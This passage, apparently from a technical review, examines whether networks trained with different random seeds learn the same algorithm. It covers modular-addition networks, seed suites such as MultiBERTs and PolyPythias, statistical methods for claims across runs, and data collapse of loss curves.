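This network is always right, but it has no circle and no frequencies. A single sine wave in each input would explain only about 61 percent of the variance in h₁, so the network would fail the fitted-wave test. It might still pass a test based on the definition of an approximate coset, because with b fixed, h₃ is active on a run of consecutive numbers, which is an approximate coset with step size 1. The fitted-wave test is therefore the better test of the theory.

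The weights of trained networks can also depart from exact sine waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained one-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 and found that their input weights were close to square waves. The best-fitting cosine explains about 81 percent of the variance in a perfect square wave, so whether these units count as sinusoidal depends on how close a fit is required. Each unit still had one dominant frequency, and the phase of its output wave was almost exactly the sum of its two input phases.

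That structure is distinct from high accuracy, since it was present even in networks that failed the task. When Swaroop gave 30 percent of the training examples wrong labels, the networks answered only 0.4 percent of new questions correctly. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8 percent.

### The networks that use half of all numbers as frequencies

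Swaroop's networks also count against the logarithmic prediction. They received each number as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number, and had no layer for learning coordinates. Their frequencies were spread roughly evenly over 1 to 48, the full range available for n = 97, although ln 97 is only 4.6. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found all 11 available frequencies in a one-hot network with n = 23. Within each frequency, the units' phases were spread evenly, so the units' errors mostly canceled when the network added their outputs.

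McCracken and colleagues knew about this exception. For moduli from 59 to 66, they confirmed that one-layer, one-hot networks learn about n/2 frequencies, and that adding either a second layer or learned coordinates greatly reduces the number. They do not know why. Theorem 4.7 does not explain the difference, because it gives a sufficient number of frequencies and n/2 is more than that. Using all the frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones most clearly. For n = 59, the right answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

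Accuracy does not determine the number of frequencies either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime n, networks with enough ReLU units and suitable random phases can give the right answer using any chosen nonzero frequencies, even just one. The number of frequencies in a trained network is therefore a finding about what training produces.

Whether the one-hot networks run the algorithm depends on how it is defined. If the definition includes a number of frequencies that grows as log n, as McCracken and colleagues' minimal template does, then these networks do not run it, and the universality claim must exclude them. If the definition only requires a network to combine the outputs of units with different frequencies to get the answer, then they do run it, but their number of frequencies no longer counts as evidence. Using the broad definition to claim that the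 algorithm is universal and the narrow one to claim that it makes successful predictions would be inconsistent.

### Choosing the level of description in advance

A change of description can be legitimate even when it makes very different-looking networks match. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seem to need nearly every frequency when analyzed like addition networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that, modulo 113, this complexity disappears if researchers first relabel each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding the exponents, and the paper finds that the network runs a Clock algorithm on the exponents. The relabeling comes from the mathematics of the task, so researchers could have specified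 it before training any network. A match would be much weaker evidence if the relabeling were fitted to each network separately.

To claim that two networks run the same algorithm, researchers should therefore name the level of description before the test and give an example of an accurate network that would fail it. For modular addition, the main candidates are:

| Claim about a network | Do transformers with constant and standard attention agree? | An accurate network that would fail |
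|---|---|---|
| The right answer's score does not depend on a − b | Often not | A Pizza network |
| Inputs to first-layer units of one frequency form a disc | Yes, approximately | A multilayer network that receives a and b side by side |
| Each first-layer unit follows one main frequency | Yes, in most units | The network with three ReLU units |
| The number of frequencies grows as log n | Yes, in the tests so far | A one-layer, one-hot network |
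| It answers every question correctly | Yes, if both have learned the task | None |

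## Model suites that vary only the random seed

Researchers can train thousands of small networks on modular addition, but language models cost far more to train, so many studies of them rely on a single run. To find out how much language models depend on the seed, researchers use suites of models that one team trained with the same architecture, data and recipe, changing only the seed. The runs in a suite usually reach similar losses and learn at a similar pace, but they can answer many questions differently, and some differences appear only after further training.

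### What a seed changes

The starting weights and the data order, which a seed normally fixes together, can each affect the result. Let yᵢⱼ be the measured behavior of a network that starts from weights i and sees the data in order j. Then

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all runs, aᵢ is the effect of the starting weights, bⱼ is the effect of the data order, and cᵢⱼ is whatever is specific to that combination. Most suites change the weights and the order together. They show how much the total varies from run to run, but not which effect is responsible.

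To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, experimenters have to train a network on each combination of the two, which takes 100 runs for ten of each. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this with small transformers. They scored each network on how well it generalized after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a new task. If the starting weights mattered most, weights that scored well with their original data order should also have scored well with the other nine. The correlation was −0.12, and the corresponding figure for data orders was 0.02.

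The best of the ten original runs scored about 0.41. Its starting weights averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other starting weights. A good result therefore seems to depend mainly on the combination of starting weights and data order. But Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much of cᵢⱼ would recur in a second run of the same combination.

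### The main suites

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021). They wanted researchers to be able to distinguish a finding about one trained model from a finding about the procedure that produced it. Training each version took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialized chips.

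Repeating training with different seeds is much more expensive for larger models. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, to study how models change with training and size. They decided against repeating the runs with different seeds because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) in total, more than half of them for the largest model. The 410-million-weight model took only 2,540.

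*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the original run at each of five small model sizes, giving ten seeds per size. It also describes two earlier suites of models that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Karamcheti and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 in 2021, and Madaan and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 in 2024.

| Suite | Runs | Number of weights | Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Public? |
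|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues | 25 | One size, with 12 layers | 28 for each of five runs, and only the final model for the rest | Yes |
| GPT-2 runs, Karamcheti and colleagues | 10 | 124 million and 355 million | 600 per run | Yes |
| Llama 2 runs, Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7 billion | 21 analyzed | No |
| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | 50 | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million, with ten runs each | 154 per run | Yes |

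Some newer experiments use many more seeds but much smaller models. Yang and Park, for example, trained 278 six-layer transformers. In 2026, they and another team also reused the PolyPythias language models instead of training new ones of the same size.

Results from a suite apply to the training recipe its creators used, which may differ from that of the model they set out to reproduce. Sellam and colleagues did not have BERT's exact training data when they trained the MultiBERTs, and they changed a few settings. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. The researchers suggest that both randomness and the changes in training may explain these differences.

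### Ten seeds at five sizes

All 50 PolyPythias models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. The seed changed both the starting weights and the training sequences. The software shuffled whole documents before cutting the text into fixed-length sequences, so the sequences differed between seeds in content as well as order.

Training followed a similar course in nearly every run. Models began to beat chance on the easier tests after about 1,000 steps. By about 10,000 steps, simple classifiers could extract nearly as much linguistic information from the models' representations as at the end of training. This information included parts of speech, the names of people and places, and the topic of a text. The amount they could extract varied little between seeds.

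The curves for different model sizes also matched closely, with average correlations across seven linguistic tasks of 0.99 for the classifiers' scores and 0.94 for a measure of how fast the representations were changing. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will be highly correlated.

The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

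κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model chooses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both models choose each of four options equally often, pₑ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions.

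The team compared each model with the seed-0 model of the same size. Kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. Accuracy alone would not produce that much agreement. In the original Pythia experiments, the model with 410 million weights answered about 52 percent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions. Two such models with independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.13. Models trained with different seeds therefore share many of their correct answers and mistakes, but they still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

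Kappa was higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models could barely do the tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers then. High agreement between seeds can therefore reflect shared errors early in training that disappear as the models learn.

### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier by the same test. A single training run at the largest size with this recipe might therefore have about a one-in-five chance of producing an unusual model. This estimate is rough, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 to 56 percent.

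The team analyzed these runs with a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method summarizes the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, then uses a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into a few states. The stable runs passed through the same five states in the same order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They diverged from the stable runs' sequence long before their test scores fell.

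These paths do not yet provide a practical warning, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. At the largest size, the time spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy, but this figure comes from only ten runs, two of which were very different from the rest. At the four smaller sizes, time spent in each state explained between 3 and 75 percent.

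### Different paths at the same loss

Runs can also train differently when none of them fails. Hu and colleagues applied their method to the five MultiBERTs runs with saved checkpoints and found two groups, of two and three runs. Early in training, the average weight rose in one group and fell in the other. All five runs eventually reached about the same average, and their losses fell at roughly the same rate throughout. It is not known whether this difference affected what the models could do.

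The same study shows that sensitivity to the seed can depend on the architecture and training settings. Hu and colleagues trained 40 copies of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using the setup in which Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock algorithm. Some copies learned the task thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. When they added layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, and used smaller batches, the networks learned about 30 times faster and the differences between seeds nearly vanished.

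They also did the reverse with ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 40 runs had all followed the same path. They removed its normalization and its residual connections, which let information skip layers. The runs then took different paths. Those on the more direct path needed 3,530 steps on average to reach a modest level of accuracy, while those that took a detour needed 7,260. The original 40 runs did agree, but their agreement depended on design choices they all shared.

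### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently under other conditions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for this problem in 2020. According to Sellam and colleagues, D'Amour's team found substantial differences between models of the same architecture on "stress tests," which probe specific weaknesses.

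An overall score can hide such differences even on a single test. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of the ten largest PolyPythias models preferred the sentence that expressed a stereotype in a pair of sentences. The overall rate differed by 3.94 percentage points between the highest and lowest seeds. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the difference was 19.44 points.

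Part of the larger figure may be noise from a small set of questions. If ten models each had a 60 percent chance of preferring the stereotype in any pair, and their choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 points between the highest and lowest scores over 70 pairs. Yahia and colleagues also found that the seeds with the least biased scores on this test were not the least biased on a second one, so the results do not show that some seeds are generally less biased.

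### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

Yang and Park provide stronger evidence that models can differ in an important way that doesn't show up in the loss. They trained their 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city only by a code and never gave its coordinates, so a model had to infer the cities' relative positions from the statements.

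They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test examples mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final losses before fine-tuning all fell within a 5 percent band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only three models scored at least 0.40. Another 216 scored no more than 0.205, a level that models without a common map of the two regions could nearly reach. Models with lower losses did somewhat better on average (correlation −0.41), but the 27 models with the lowest losses included only two of the 15 best on the mixed test, about as many as random selection would find.

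Small differences in loss do not explain the result. Yang and Park repeated the experiment with 266 of the seeds, starting each from the checkpoint where its loss first fell to a value shared by all of them. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Random variation in fine-tuning does not explain most of this range either. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the original training seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance.

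To test whether the representations caused these differences, they trained two poor models to imitate the activations of one of the best models at the fifth of six layers. They continued this imitation training during fine-tuning, and the poor models' accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07, even though the models' predictions became more alike. This is good evidence that the representation matters, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained, because the best models had scored at least 0.40.

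Yang and Park have less evidence about how early the important differences arise. Their pictures of the models' internal maps show differences early in training that persist to the end, but simple measures of the maps' geometry barely predicted which models would generalize. The clearest numerical evidence comes from the checkpoints with matched losses, where accuracy after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy after fine-tuning from the end of training. But the models had completed at least a third of their training by these checkpoints.

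Part of the result holds for real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the PolyPythias models on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as a person's city and that city's country. Accuracy across the ten seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. Training the worst of the smaller models to imitate a better seed's activations at a deep layer raised its average accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that only held the model close to its own earlier activations reached 0.26.

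### What seed variation can test

Repeated runs can refute the claim that every seed leads to a certain behavior. They also measure the noise floor, which is the variation between runs that differ only in seed. Researchers need this number before they can attribute a difference between two networks to architecture or data.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows why. It tests whether language models with 3 billion weights benefit from an initial round of training on artificial sequences. The researchers had the resources for only one run of most settings, but they trained the most important one with three seeds. Its average score on a range of tasks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the scores of models without the initial training differed by only 0.5 points across seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points,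 so with a single seed the researchers could have reported either harm or benefit.

As with the image classifiers that relied on grass, adding more seeds cannot reveal the influence of something that all the runs share. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a remarkably similar internal organization in four seeds of a model with 3 million weights, including a prominent part that handled spaces. All four models used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and it often treated a space as a separate token. The team attributes the importance of spaces partly to this.

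The shared learning phases in PolyPythias have a similar weakness. The models' representations changed fastest around step 2,000, near the end of the warm-up period in which the learning rate rises to its maximum, and then changed more slowly as the learning rate fell. Every run had the same number of steps and the same warm-up, so this schedule may explain much of the shared timing. Van der Wal and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar phases in models like BERT and in an older kind of recurrent network, which is some evidence that the phases are more general. A direct test would be to change the schedule and check whether the phases moved with it.

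Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In PolyPythias, none of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had the loss spikes that appeared in two of the ten runs at the largest size. Even those largest models had only 410 million weights, a small fraction of the size of today's leading systems. Developers rarely train frontier models twice, so there is little evidence about how much two of them would differ if only the seed changed.

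## Statistics for claims across seeds

A researcher who tests 25 language models on 10,000 questions each collects 250,000 answers. These answers provide plenty of data about those 25 models, but the sample size for claims about the procedure that produced them is 25, because the procedure ran only 25 times.

### Counting runs instead of test questions

For a claim about a training procedure, the unit of replication is the training run, which researchers have to repeat independently. Testing one run on many questions is like measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times, which gives a precise figure for that patient but almost no information about other patients.

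Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between two training methods with the same true performance. They calculated 95 percent intervals by resampling only the test items, which ignores variation between seeds. When the seed had a large effect, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53 percent of the time. Extra runs did not raise that percentage, because the intervals narrowed as the estimates improved.

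When researchers cannot repeat the training, for instance because they buy access to a finished model, the test data are the only source of variation left to study (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*). The conclusions then apply to that model, not to the procedure used to train it.

### Three sources of variance

Suppose researchers pretrain S models, fine-tune each one T times, and test all of them on the same m items. If the sources of variation simply add up, the variance of the average score is about

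σ_P²/S + σ_F²/(ST) + σ_I²/m

where σ_P², σ_F² and σ_I² are the variances due to the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test items. More fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term, and more test items shrink only the third. To reduce the first, researchers have to pretrain more models. A claim about one fixed benchmark can ignore the third term, but a claim about the broader ability that the benchmark samples cannot.

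The relative size of these terms depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai analyzed 125 fine-tuned networks, five from each of the 25 MultiBERTs. The pretraining seed accounted for about 38 percent of the run-to-run variance in accuracy on two language tasks and 13 percent on a third. At 38 percent, the design effect is 2.5, so the 125 networks provide about as much information as 50 independent runs.

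The pretraining seed can matter more when the test differs from the training data. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two networks agreed on 93.6 percent of ordinary examples if they came from the same pretrained model and 90.1 percent if they did not. On the harder half of a test designed to catch superficial strategies, the figures were 88.3 and 81.9 percent.

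### How much of the variation is harmless?

Some differences between runs reflect the particular test set more than the quality of the networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

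The reason is that the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. If a share εᵢ of runs misclassifies image i, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost as large as the observed 0.149. On an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks would have an estimated standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, so choosing the luckiest seed would gain almost nothing.

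Jordan also found cases where the variation is real. The corresponding standard deviation was 0.52 points when training stopped after 4 passes through the data instead of 64. For a large version of BERT with unstable fine-tuning, it was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

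Variation between runs can matter for a universality claim even when it is harmless for accuracy. In Jordan's experiment, 36 percent of the runs classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly, and 61 percent classified another correctly. The experiment is strong evidence both that runs of this procedure have the same accuracy and that they give different answers on some images.

### What unanimous runs show

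Suppose a share p of all the runs that a procedure could produce would show some behavior. The probability that S independent runs all show it is pˢ. If all S do, researchers can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on p is therefore

p ≥ 0.05^(1/S)

| Runs, all showing the behavior | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
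| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even if a behavior appears in five out of five runs, 45 percent of all runs could lack it. A single exception weakens even a claim about "nearly every" run, because the lower bound on the share of runs with the behavior is 74 percent for ten out of ten but 61 percent for nine out of ten.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws from the population the claim covers. If pretraining determines the behavior, twenty-five networks fine-tuned from five pretrained models may count as only five independent runs, which lowers the bound from 89 to 55 percent. The bound also applies only to the training recipe that the runs share.

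Researchers can use the same method for a continuous measurement if they set a tolerance in advance and count the runs that fall within it.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

An average score needs a different method, because both the seeds and the test items contribute to its uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose:

1. Make a table of results with a row for each test item and a column for each pretraining seed. If a pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, average over them.
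2. Draw columns at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all. Draw the rows in the same way.
3. Compute the score for each drawn column on the drawn rows, then average the scores.
4. Repeat the draws many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from seeds and items together.

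The method can also compare two procedures. If researchers modify each of the original pretrained models, they use the same draws for the modified and unmodified versions, so the effects of individual seeds largely cancel out. If the two groups of models come from separate pretraining runs, they draw seeds separately for each group but use the same test items for both. The p-value for an improvement is the share of draws in which the supposedly better procedure does worse.

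Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias. They trained a small classifier on top of each of the 25 MultiBERTs to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between a model's tendency to associate an occupation with one gender and the gender balance of that occupation in the United States. Accuracy was similar for all the pretraining seeds, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

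To test whether pretraining caused this range, they trained five classifiers on each pretrained model and averaged their bias scores. These averages had a spread of 0.11, while averages of random groups of five classifiers had a spread of only 0.05. The two spreads should be about equal if pretraining made no difference. Averaging five independent scores should reduce the spread by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The averages for the pretrained models varied about 2.2 times more than those for the random groups, or roughly as much as single classifiers. Retraining the classifier therefore changed the bias score little, and most of the variation came from pretraining.

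The team then continued training each model on text with its gendered pronouns swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001. Training 25 new models on such text from the start lowered the score further, from 0.256 to 0.192, but the p-value was 0.132. A researcher who resampled only the seeds, ignoring the choice of occupations, would have found a p-value of 0.005 and reported a clear improvement that the full analysis does not support. Resampling only the occupations would have given 0.053.

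Resampling works poorly with very few runs, because it understates the variance between S runs by a factor of (S − 1)/S, which is one half for two runs. In simulations of a similar method by Knopov and Shvai, nominal 95 percent intervals from two runs per procedure in some cases contained the true value only 73 percent of the time. Resampling also fails for unanimous yes-or-no results, since every resample is unanimous too and the interval has no width. The bound in the table above is suitable for those results.

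### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

A small experiment can easily miss a large difference between two groups of networks. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to conclude that the groups are the same, though researchers often do.

Suppose each group has n runs with standard deviation σ, and the true averages differ by Δ. The difference between the measured averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5 percent level detects a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

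Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per group, or 17 if researchers also have to estimate σ from the data. A difference half as large takes about 63. With five runs per group, the test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about 70 percent of the time.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a new method tested with five seeds per method did not differ significantly from the baselines in one noisy test environment. The researchers then estimated that the test had only a 33 percent chance of detecting a difference if the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as high. The chance was 69 percent with 10 seeds and 84 percent with 15. When they ran 15 seeds, the method differed significantly from every baseline.

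Yes-or-no outcomes can require even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared a network with memory to one without, and calculated that it would take 93 seeds to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that learn a task.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, researchers assume that two procedures differ by at least a margin δ, and they claim equivalence only if the data rule this out. They choose δ before the experiment as the smallest difference they would consider important. At the usual 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and δ.

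Knopov and Shvai reanalyzed a comparison of two training methods that had two runs per method. The methods' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the confidence interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data were compatible with no difference and with a difference four times the margin. Given how much the runs varied, the experiment had only about a 3 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence even if the methods were identical.

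For two identical procedures, the number of runs per group that gives an 80 percent chance of success is about

n = 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² ≈ 17.1 s²/δ²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. In this example s was 0.008, which gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. If the true difference were 0.0056, the researchers would need about 42, because a difference closer to the margin is harder to distinguish from one beyond it.

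Two training procedures can differ measurably and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. Knopov and Shvai compared two fine-tuning learning rates for the MultiBERTs on one of the sentence-comparison tasks. Accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.52, so the difference is almost certainly real but well within a one-point margin. On a smaller test of the same kind, accuracy varied so much between runs that testing equivalence within that margin would require 636 runs per group.

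These tests compare averages, whereas a universality claim usually concerns individual networks. Two architectures could have the same average even if one sometimes fails badly and otherwise does slightly better. Five runs would often include no failures, and researchers could then conclude too easily that the architectures are equivalent. To support a claim about nearly every network, they also need to count how many runs fall within the tolerance.

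### What to report

Standards for comparing training procedures developed partly in response to studies that relied on a few seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each source in the training procedure. Resampling the data changed the scores most. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Their effect was about as large as that of data order or hyperparameter search.

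They recommended varying as many of these sources as possible. Runs that share an arbitrary choice have correlated results, so adding more of them soon stops helping, as with related models. In their experiments, 100 runs that varied only the starting weights estimated a procedure's performance no better than about two fully independent runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended that studies with few runs report intervals instead of single averages, and calculate them by resampling the runs within each task. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends justifying the number of seeds with a pilot experiment of perhaps ten runs. But Knopov and Shvai found that pilots of five runs per group often underestimated the variance, so experiments designed to succeed 80 percent of the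 time succeeded only 60 to 66 percent of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78 to 80 percent but required about 50 percent more runs.

Papers should give the result of every run, because an average and a standard deviation can hide rare failures. In a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in seed, Knopov and Shvai found that the worst network was 8 percentage points less accurate than the median. Ten randomly chosen runs would include none of the worst 5 percent about 60 percent of the time.

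Researchers should also report any runs they exclude, and why. Van der Wal and colleagues kept their two outliers and analyzed them. If they had dropped both and reported that all eight remaining runs were stable, the lower bound on the frequency of stable runs would have been 69 percent, rather than the 49 percent obtained from all ten runs.

The number of comparisons also matters. If researchers examine 100 possible features that each appear in half of all runs, on average about three will appear in all five runs of an experiment by chance. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the lower bound from five unanimous runs falls from 55 to 22 percent, and the bound from 25 unanimous runs falls from 89 to 74 percent.

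A null result should be worded no more strongly than the size of the experiment supports. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trained every model with three seeds, and it states that three seeds can establish "the absence of a *large* effect, not the absence of an effect."

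## Data collapse onto a common curve

A final score reduces a training run to one number, but every run also produces a loss curve with thousands of measurements. Researchers can therefore check whether two networks improved in the same way, as well as whether they ended at the same level. Networks of different sizes have different losses and train for different lengths of time, so researchers have to rescale the curves before comparing them. Physicists call it data collapse when curves from different systems coincide after rescaling by a stated rule. Since 2025, several teams have reported it in neural networks.

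### Collapse in physics

A classic example involves liquids and their vapors, whose densities become equal at the critical temperature. The coexistence curve, which plots both densities against temperature, differs from one substance to the next. Dividing each temperature by the substance's critical temperature, and each density by its density at the critical point, makes the curves of many simple fluids coincide. Bhattacharjee and Seno (2001), in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, trace data collapse to an observation of this kind by Rushbrooke.

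The collapse is strong evidence of a shared law because only two measured numbers per fluid are used to align its entire curve. These numbers can only stretch or shrink the curve, so fluids whose curves had different shapes would not line up.

Physicists use the same idea to compare samples of one material that differ in size. Suppose a quantity m depends on a sample's length L and on its distance t from the critical temperature, and that it obeys

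m(t, L) = L^d f(t/L^c)

Plotting m/L^d against t/L^c then puts samples of every size on the single curve f. Researchers often don't know the exponents d and c in advance, so they look for the values that give the best collapse. To take the judgment out of this search, Bhattacharjee and Seno defined a measure of the mismatch:

P = (1/N) Σ |L_j^(−d) m_ij − E_p(L_j^(−c) t_ij)|

Here m_ij and t_ij belong to the ith measurement on sample j, and E_p is a curve drawn through the rescaled data from another sample p. The sum covers every pair of samples, but only where their data overlap. N is the number of comparisons, and P is zero for a perfect collapse. In a test on a simple model with 10 to 90 sites, minimizing P gave d = 0.997 ± 0.04, compared with the exact value of 1.

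According to *Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* (2023), other measures also amount to estimating the differences between rescaled data sets. Such measures can mislead, because a rescaling that shrinks all the numbers also shrinks their differences. *Criticality-enhanced Electric Field Gradient Sensor with Single Trapped Ions* (2023) therefore recommends dividing the differences by the height of the common curve. *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections* warns that data can sometimes be "shoehorned into collapse" with incorrect parameters.

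### Loss curves of different-sized networks

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, looked for collapse in small networks. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on two tasks, predicting the next pixel in small gray images and predicting moves in chess games. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) to reproduce an artificial mathematical function. Within each task, the networks differed in width, and the team averaged over five seeds to reduce noise.

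Larger networks trained on more data. For a network with p weights, the team estimated t*(p), the number of tokens at which a network of that size makes the best use of the computing spent on it, and ended training there. It then rescaled each loss curve by the rule

ℓ(x, p, ω) = [L(x t*(p), p, ω) − L₀] / [L(t*(p), p, ω) − L₀]

where L(t, p, ω) is the test loss after t tokens with seed ω, and x is the fraction of training completed. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of computing would remove. The team estimated it by fitting a power law to the final losses. What remains after subtracting L₀ is the reducible loss, so a normalized value of 1.5 means that the reducible loss is still 1.5 times its final size.

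The normalized curves nearly coincided. To put a number on this, Qiu and colleagues compared two quantities:

Δ(x) = (standard deviation of ℓ) / (mean of ℓ), across all sizes and seeds

σ(x, p) = (standard deviation of L − L₀) / (mean of L − L₀), across seeds at one size

The collapse deviation Δ measures how far apart the normalized curves are, and σ is the noise floor of the reducible loss before normalization. With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of training. With a learning rate that fell to zero, Δ was below σ for as much as the last half of training. The team calls this supercollapse and found it in all three tasks.

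The curves no longer collapsed when the team scaled the training settings poorly. The perceptrons were normally trained with μP, a rule that adjusts the learning rate and starting weights to a network's width. When the team gave every width the same learning rate instead, the curves separated, even for small networks whose final losses were virtually identical. For chess, the best amount of data grew as p^1.02. When the team used p^1.2 instead, the final losses became only slightly worse, but the larger networks' curves shifted clearly downward. The shape of a loss curve can therefore be a more sensitive test of scaling than the final loss.

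The team also varied the depth of the chess transformers. The curves for different depths collapsed fairly well, with a small shift that might or might not disappear in larger networks.

### Why power laws produce a collapse

With a constant learning rate, the average loss curves roughly followed a sum of two power laws:

L = L₀ + t^(−u) + p^(−v)

The scaling exponents u and v describe how loss falls with data and model size. Choosing suitable units removes any constant factors. The fit was close for the images and worse for chess.

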